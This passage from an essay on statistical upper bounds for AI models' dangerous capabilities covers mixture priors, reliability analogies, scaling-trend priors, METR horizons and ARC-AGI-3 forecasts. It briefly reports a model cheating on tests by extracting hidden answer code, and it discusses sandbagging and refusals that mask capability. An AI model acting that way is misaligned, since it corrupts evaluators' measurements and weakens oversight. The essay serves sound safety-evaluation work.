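A robust mixture prior guards against the possibility that the old data are irrelevant. The analyst mixes two distributions, as with the exceptional tasks in the previous section, but here one is fitted to the old data and the other is vague.

For the hacking task, the analyst might give 90% of the weight to the Beta(1, 201) distribution from the 200 failures and 10% to a uniform distribution. Ten new failures reduce the uniform distribution's weight from 10% to 1%, and the 95% bound is 1.5%, almost the same as with full pooling. An even split gives a bound of 4.9%. If the new model had succeeded once in ten attempts, the uniform distribution's weight would have risen from 10% to 18%, and with two successes to 84%, so the protection again depends on visible successes.

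*The fairy tale of the mysteries of mixtures*, Egidi's guest post on Andrew Gelman's blog, applies a mixture prior to two invented groups of 15 patients who receive different doses of a drug. Six patients survive in the first group and one in the second. Using the first group's result as the prior for the second makes the drug appear to help, while a weak prior makes it appear to do serious harm. A mixture with 20% weight on the first group's result gives an estimate in between.

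A reader objected that the answer now depends on which group the analyst calls old, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same answer in either order. Egidi replied that trials do arrive in sequence and that the aim is to detect conflict between them.

The objection matters for AI tests because discounting old results is cautious only when they were failures. Suppose an earlier checkpoint succeeded in 60 of 200 attempts and the new one fails all ten of its attempts after safety training. Counting the old results in full gives a 95% upper bound of about 34%, and ignoring them gives 23.8%. An evaluator who discounts all old evidence by the same rule would report the lower figure for a model that may only have learned to refuse. Successes by a weaker version are evidence that the skill exists, so they should not be discounted the way its failures should be.

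### Replacing software with a better version

Safety engineers face a similar problem when they replace a system that has a long record. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst case when an assessor is confident, but not certain, that the new software is no worse than the old.

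Suppose the old software fails on 0.1% of demands. If the assessor is certain the replacement is no worse, its expected failure rate is at most 0.1%. If the assessor is only 90% confident, the limit rises to 10.1%, because the software could fail every time in the remaining 10% of cases. A few tests remove most of this pessimism. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the old rate is at most 0.1% and 90% confident that the new software is no worse. Ten runs without a failure lower the worst-case expected rate from 11.1% to 0.5%, and a thousand lower it to 0.104%. As in the earlier worst-case analysis, more runs cannot lower it below the stated 0.1%.

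Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old software's distribution of failure rates as the prior for new software, even when the assessor is sure the new software is better. This prior is cautious before any tests but becomes optimistic afterwards. In the worst case, the new software is exactly as good as the old if the old is very reliable, and only moderately unreliable if the old is bad. Moderately unreliable software can pass many tests, so a clean record does less to rule it out than very unreliable software. In one example, after 100,000 runs without a failure, the worst-case expected failure rate is about three times the rate this prior gives.

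If engineers presume that a new version of safety software is better than the old one, they can use the old version's failure record to limit their estimate of the danger from the new version. Evaluators can't use an older AI model's record this way when they presume the new model is better, because a better model succeeds more often at dangerous tasks. To use the engineers' argument, they would need confidence that the new model is *no more* capable than the old one.

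The table shows how much confidence it takes. Based on the 200 failures, the evaluators are 95% sure that the old model's rate is at most 1.5%. Each bound is the worst case over all priors consistent with that 95% belief and with the confidence in the left-hand column.

| Confidence that the new model is no more capable at the task | Worst-case 95% bound after ten new failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28.1% |
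| 90% | 12.7% |
| 95% | 8.6% |
| 99% | 3.4% |
| 100% | 1.5% |

At 50% confidence, the bound is looser than the 25.9% bound from the ten new failures alone. High confidence may be reasonable for a smaller, cheaper version of the old model, or for the same model with fewer tools. It would be hard to defend for a successor trained with more computing power. Even in software engineering, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case of practitioners quantifying such a belief.

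A longer record of the old system can even increase the evidence needed from the new one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers an autonomous vehicle that has driven without a fatality in one city and now moves to another. Up to a point, a longer record in the first city can reduce the driving needed in the second, but beyond that point the driving needed rises without limit. A very long clean record suggests that the vehicle is nearly perfect in the first city, and the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out that it is dangerous in the second.

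The hacking task shows the same effect. Suppose the evaluators are 90% confident that both models have success rates of at most 1%, and want to claim that the new model's rate is at most 5%. After ten new failures alone, the worst-case confidence in the claim is 93.1%. Adding the 200 old failures lowers it to 64.6%, because those failures are more probable if the old model has no ability and the new one has a rate just above 5% than if both models succeed 1% of the time. The evaluators don't have to think the first combination is likely for it to set the worst case, but a skill that appeared between the two checkpoints would produce the same pattern.

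The argument also applies when the same system is used in a new environment, but the assessor has to believe that the new conditions are no more demanding than the old ones. Littlewood and colleagues cite the guidance unit of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, wrongly believing this. An AI model given new tools or a larger budget is also the same system in a new environment, and evaluators have more reason than the rocket engineers did to expect a change.

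### Evidence from other model families

Models from other developers can be useful when the new model has no close predecessor. Luettgau and colleagues name model families as one of the sources of variation that a hierarchical model of test results can include, on the grounds that similar models may perform similarly. A simple random-effects version is

log-odds of success = overall average + task effect + family effect + model effect.

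The family effects come from one normal distribution, and the effects of individual models within a family come from another. As with tasks, the less families differ, the more one family's failures lower the estimates for the others.

It is hard to estimate how much families differ. Evaluators may have results from only a handful of families, and, as with the nuclear plants, more data on each one don't help much. Pawel and colleagues suggest that the power prior behaves as it does for the same reason, since two data sets are far too few to show how much data sets vary.

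Even if evaluators know the effects of four families exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation between families runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed one. If the observed standard deviation is 1 on the log-odds scale, a family two standard deviations above average has odds of success 3 times the average at the low end of this interval and about 1,700 times at the high end. With ten families, the interval narrows to 0.69–1.8 times the observed value. If every family has failed every attempt, evaluators can't calculate an observed standard deviation, so their estimate of the spread has to come from the hyperprior.

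Shared training data make the problem worse. Developers who train on much of the same public text may produce models with the same gaps. Suppose differences in training data account for three-quarters of the variance among families trained on unrelated data. Families trained on the same data would lack that variance, so the standard deviation observed among them would be only half as large. That spread may still be right for another family trained on the same text, but it is too small for a model whose developer has a private collection of exploits, which is the model for which a bound matters most.

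Littlewood and colleagues raise two objections to such hierarchical models in nuclear safety. Assessors have to state their beliefs about every possible relationship between the systems, when stating beliefs about even one system is hard. They also have to show that the systems are similar enough, which is especially hard for software. Both objections apply to AI models. The ordering argument avoids them when a model from another family is clearly stronger at the task, because the stronger model's failures put an upper bound on the new model's capability without estimating how families vary.

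### Carrying results over from an earlier checkpoint

A developer that relies on results from an earlier checkpoint is claiming that the two checkpoints are equivalent, and other industries restrict such claims. According to Salako and colleagues, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider it reasonable to object that this wastes relevant evidence. To qualify for the US Food and Drug Administration's simplified approval, a new medical device must be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For a dangerous capability, the corresponding claim would be that later training did not raise the success rate by more than a stated factor.

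Evaluators can test part of that claim by running both checkpoints on easier tasks that need the same skill. Suppose the old checkpoint succeeds at 30 of 100 such tasks and the new one at 33 of another 100. The 95% upper confidence bound on the ratio of their odds is about 1.9. If the same ratio held at the hard task, the evaluators could use the row for a factor of 2 in the first table and report a bound of about 2.7% instead of 25.9%. (The 2.7% treats the factor as certain, so the true error rate is somewhat above 5%.)

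The comparison can't show that the ratio holds for the hard task, because training may add one missing step that makes that task possible while hardly changing performance on the easier ones. Evaluators should therefore look at what changed between the checkpoints. A short final stage of training on tone and formatting is less likely to have added such a step than reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

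About 110 failures by the new model at the hard task would support the same 2.7% bound without the old results or any assumption about the earlier checkpoint. This would take 100 more attempts per task, or 1,200 for a suite of twelve, whereas a single comparison on easier tasks could serve every task in the suite that depends on the same skill.

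## Priors drawn from scaling trends

A model that has failed a hard task ten times has usually succeeded at easier ones. Evaluators can use those successes to estimate its general ability, then predict its success rate on the hard task from how quickly success falls as difficulty rises. They can use this prediction as a prior and update it on the ten failures. This prior is based on more evidence than a Beta(1, 19) chosen by judgement, but the evidence comes from other tasks, and the prediction often extrapolates a curve beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

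### From a trend to a success rate

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, places test-takers and questions on one scale. In its simplest form, each AI model has an ability A, each task has a difficulty D, and

log-odds of success = s × (A − D).

The model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the slope s determines how quickly the chance of success rises or falls as ability moves above or below that point. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of results. Two models don't need to have attempted the same tasks, as long as other models link the tasks they did attempt.

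To turn a scaling trend into a prior, evaluators estimate the model's ability, place the dangerous task on the same scale, and convert the gap between them into a probability of success. They also have to carry the uncertainty from each step into the next, so the prior is a distribution over success rates rather than a single value.

The ability estimate can come from a capability index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes. They fitted a version of the formula above to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with a separate slope for each benchmark. GPT-4's estimated ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. A single number can't capture specialisation, though. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one about images, so a model that is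 unusually strong at coding might also be better at hacking than its index suggests.

Another source is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR estimates it by using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. The two scales are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimate C explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's horizons, through the formula

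horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

For GPT-4, the formula gives 3.8 minutes, close to the 4 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian quote. Although it leaves only 15% of the variance unexplained, its typical error is about one doubling, or a factor of two, if horizons vary across models with a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings. Individual benchmarks usually predict horizons less well. The median benchmark with enough data explained 62% of the variance.

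Scaling laws fitted across model families predict ability from training compute. Each family has its own relation between compute and ability, because some developers use compute more efficiently, but all families share the same relation between ability and success at a task. Ho and colleagues cite 2024 work of this kind by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. These laws are most useful before a model exists, when there are no benchmark scores. However, an outside evaluator may not know the training compute, and a law fitted to old training methods will underestimate a model that uses better ones.

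Placing the task on the scale is harder when no model has solved it. Maximum likelihood then puts the difficulty at infinity and the success rate at zero, just as empirical Bayes did for the twelve hacking tasks. Ho and colleagues see a milder form of this problem in their newest benchmarks, where few models score well and the method probably overestimates difficulty. This error is dangerous for an upper bound because it can put the bound below the true success rate.

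Evaluators therefore need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on AI results. Nguyen and Fithian describe how to base one on the time people take to complete a task. The analyst first estimates the difficulty of tasks that some models solve, then fits a curve relating difficulty to human completion time. An expert estimates how long the dangerous task would take a person, and the curve converts that time into a predicted difficulty.

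### A 32-hour task for a model with a 2-hour horizon

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and the hacking task would take a skilled person 32 hours, which is four doublings longer. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling, they are −2.4 at 32 hours, and the predicted success rate is 8.3%. If they fall by 1 with each doubling, they are −4, and the predicted rate is 1.8%.

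The assumed slope changes the predicted rate by a factor of nearly five, and ten failures in a row do little to correct a wrong assumption. They have a probability of 42% at the first rate and 83% at the second, so they favour the steeper slope by only about two to one. Favouring it by twenty to one would take 44 failures in a row.

Neither figure includes any uncertainty about the gap. METR (2026), a March study of METR's own modelling assumptions, gives some idea of its size. Confidence intervals for the horizon often extend a factor of two in both directions. Where no one had timed a person on a task, METR used an expert's estimate of its length, and about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true value. If tasks of the same true length also differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings, these sources of uncertainty together give the gap a standard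 deviation of two doublings.

| Prediction for the 32-hour task | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate if the gap is exactly four doublings | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Average success rate with the uncertain gap | 13% | 7% |
| 95% credible bound before the test | 40% | 33% |
| 95% credible bound after ten failures | 15% | 8% |

The uncertainty raises the average because success rates can't fall below zero, so a task that turns out easier than expected adds more to the average than an equally surprising hard task subtracts. An evaluator who reported 1.8% as the bound would omit most of the risk.

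The two slopes may even describe the same model. If individual tasks follow a slope of 1 and vary in difficulty by the spread above, their average results match a curve with a slope of about 0.65. METR fits its curves to results averaged over many tasks of similar length, so differences in difficulty have already flattened the curves. An evaluator who takes a slope of 0.6 from such a curve and then adds the full spread counts part of the spread twice, which makes the 15% bound too cautious.

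### How far the horizon and slope can be trusted

In the March study, METR compared ways of fitting success rates to task lengths. For Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. The published figures imply a slope of about 0.4 per doubling if Opus 4.6 has its own slope, and about 0.6 if all models share one. With a slope of 0.4, the prediction for the 32-hour task in the example rises from 8.3% to 17%. The shared slope predicted held-out results best, which supports 0.6. However, no task in METR's suite is longer than 30 hours, so the comparison did not test predictions for longer tasks.

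Failures on easy tasks also affect the prediction for hard ones. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve assigns almost no probability to failure on trivial tasks, so a few such failures force a shallower slope. That slope makes the predicted success rate on very long tasks too high, which at least makes an upper bound more cautious.

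Leaving out the public tasks lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of them. METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any choice of analysis. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. One of the original horizon paper's main authors wrote that same month, in a note METR (2026) published, that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

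METR's (2026) estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's frequent cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) with those attempts discarded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. With a slope of 0.6, these horizons imply success rates of 29%, 67% and at least 86% on a 32-hour task. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. A prior built on any one of them would omit the uncertainty about how to score cheating, which the interval around that estimate does not include.

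Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For a model with a 2-minute horizon, a straight line with a slope of 0.6 predicts a 9% success rate on a 30-minute task, while a completely flat curve over that region would predict 50%.

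Nguyen and Fithian warn that another flat region could lie beyond 30 hours, where there are no data. In that case, a task that looks four doublings out of reach might be only one or two doublings harder than those the model already solves. They also cite studies in which the time a task takes humans predicted AI success poorly, on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant work. Evaluators would have to show that human time predicts AI success in hacking or biology before basing a prior on it there.

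### Growth curves that agree about the past

Evaluators who want a bound for a model they haven't tested yet, such as the next checkpoint, can't estimate its ability from its own results, so they have to extend a trend over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Under their formula, the central rate multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, doubling it about every four months.

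The interval covers uncertainty about the slope of a straight-line trend, but not the possibility that the trend is curved. Nguyen and Fithian cite the critique, among others, that METR's data can't distinguish between different growth trajectories, and some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose that horizons double three times a year for two years on one trajectory, while on another the rate rises steadily from two doublings a year to four. If both have the same average horizon on a log scale, they never differ by more than 26% on any release in that period, far less than METR's usual margin of error.

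The accelerating curve is above the steady one by a factor of 1.6 four months after the last release, and by a factor of 20 after two years. A third curve, which slows from four doublings a year to two, fits the past equally well but is by then a factor of 20 below the steady one. The data would support all three, so the forecast depends on which shape the analyst considered likely beforehand. Adding more past releases helps only if growth followed one shape throughout.

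This is tolerable for a bound on the next release, because the curves still give similar predictions over so short a period. But in a safety case meant to last two years, the choice of curve would matter more than anything the evaluators measured.

### A spring forecast for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 can be used to check what forecast a trend prior would have given shortly before a large gain. In this benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), an AI model plays puzzle games without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Its score for each completed level is the ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to its own, squared, with a cap. A model that completed every level with twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. The score therefore isn't a success rate, so the following calculation, which treats it as one, is only a rough approximation.

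When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. A trend fitted to these scores alone would have been flat or falling.

A careful evaluator would have used a broader trend. With a doubling about every four months, early September was about 1.3 doublings away. Starting from 0.50%, a slope of 0.6 per doubling gives a forecast of 1.1%, and a slope of 1 gives 1.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. At the steeper slope, that rise would have taken about two years.

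A prior as wide as the one in the 32-hour example would have been too narrow. If it were centred on 1.8%, with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, its 95% upper bound would be 33%, and the probability of a score of 62.7% or more would be 1.2%.

Some of the gain may come from a change in the prompt. Both scores come from ARC Prize's standard test on its semi-private games, but when ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it changed the instructions to explicitly invite the model to carry information forward from turn to turn. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, to save an estimated $40,000, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, a repost of its announcement.

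Other figures are much less comparable. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare this figure with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard test. On the log-odds scale, the difference in setup makes the gain from Sol to Astra look three times as large as it was.

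An evaluator who updated the forecast with each new high score would have done much better than one who relied on the spring trend until September. Each bound in the table comes from a prior centred on the score in the row above, again with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. The 30.2% comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Model | Score on the standard test | 95% bound set from the previous row |
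|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 92% |

Every bound holds, but the later ones are too loose to be reassuring. Each step in the table is between 1.1 and 1.7 on the log-odds scale, so the rise was fairly even once it had begun. It looks sudden in percentages because scores near zero barely change as ability improves, which is also why the spring results contained so little information about the trend.

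A different kind of evidence did give a warning in spring. On one variant of a game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with tools and strategies researchers had built for the benchmark. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without them. ARC Prize sensibly kept such results off its official leaderboard, which is meant to measure general ability. But the 97.1% would have been more relevant to an upper bound on a dangerous capability.

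### What a trend can add to a safety argument

The main argument for a trend prior is that it uses real information when attempts are expensive. In the example with a slope of 1, it lowers the bound after ten failures to 8%, whereas a confidence bound would require about 35 failures to get that low. The trend therefore replaces about 25 attempts if the slope and spread are right.

A trend can also reveal that a result is suspiciously weak. Suppose it predicts a 40% success rate at some task, and the evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a broken tool, refusals or sandbagging would prevent any success. Ten failures in ten attempts would raise that chance to 90%, because a working test would produce ten failures only 0.6% of the time. If the predicted success rate were 1.8%, the same ten failures would raise the chance of such a problem only to 6%. The check works on tasks that the model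 ought to solve, so evaluators should include some.

OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled it, because the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Retaining the model's reasoning between turns and compacting long conversations tripled the scores without a new model. An evaluator with no prior expectations might have accepted the low scores.

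The first argument against trend priors is that they can lead evaluators to count the same evidence twice. If the capability index already includes the ten failed attempts, or a benchmark that contains the same tasks, updating on those failures again treats ten failures as twenty. In the 32-hour example, the odds in favour of the steeper slope would rise from 2:1 to 4:1 without any new evidence. Using an index and a time horizon as two independent estimates of ability causes a similar error, because both depend on many of the same skills and may share blind spots. Evaluators can avoid the first problem by removing the dangerous tasks and close copies of them from the index before fitting the trend.

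A more serious danger is that a forecast can replace a test. After failing to get a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. It concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. This was probably the best available estimate, and METR was open about its basis. But evaluators test new models partly to find out whether one has departed from the trend, and they can't learn that from the trend itself.

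A model can also be on trend and still be unsafe. In an earlier report, METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because its horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was on trend. That inference depended on a previous judgement that models somewhat beyond GPT-5 would still be far from dangerous. Without such a margin, steady progress is enough to cross a threshold. The model in the example has a 2-hour horizon. If the trend continues, with horizons doubling every four months, its successor a year later would have a 16-hour horizon. At a slope of 0.6, the predicted success rate on the 32-hour task would rise from 8.3% to 35%.

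### Allowing for a break in the trend

Evaluators can allow for the trend failing by using a mixture prior like the one for exceptional tasks, but with a whole model as the exception. With probability q, the trend has broken and the success rate follows a much broader distribution. Otherwise, the trend prior applies.

Before any test, even a small q can raise the bound substantially. For the trend prior with a slope of 1 and a bound of 33%, a 10% chance of a break, with a uniform prior on the success rate if one has occurred, raises the bound to 62%. The ARC-AGI-3 forecast used nearly the same prior. The mixture would have raised its probability of a score as high as Astra's from 1.2% to about 5%, but the bound would still have been slightly too low.

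After ten failures, the same 10% prior probability of a break has almost no effect on the bound, as with the exceptional tasks. The probability of a break falls to 1.4%, so the bound rises only from 8.2% to 8.6%. With q at 50%, the bound is about 12%. A smaller break is harder to exclude. If a break would put the success rate at exactly 10%, ten failures lower its probability only from 10% to 5%. An evaluator should therefore state both the size of the gain from a break and the probability of the break.

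Backtesting can help set a prior drawn from a scaling trend. The evaluator picks a past date, fits the trend only to results from before it, and sets upper bounds for later models. Comparing those bounds with the models' actual results shows how often the bounds were too low and by how much. The evaluator then repeats this for other dates. To resemble the real problem, the backtest should concentrate on tasks that every model had failed up to the chosen date. If one release in 20 scored far above its forecast, a uniform prior on the rate of such misses gives a 9% chance that the next release will do the same.

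Twenty releases are few for a backtest. A method whose "95%" bounds are too low 15% of the time would still have an 18% chance of making at most one error in 20 releases. The releases also aren't independent, because one new training method can improve several developers' models within a few months. The evaluator must also set the slope, the spread and the definition of a break before looking at the later results, or the backtest will only confirm choices made with hindsight.

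The rate of trend breaks on benchmarks may also differ from the rate on dangerous tasks. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of ten members of the public could complete, so a model that learned to explore and plan as people do could be expected to solve them. A hacking task that few experts can complete may stay out of reach for longer. But developers train models heavily on programming, and a gain there could carry over to hacking before it appears in any index.
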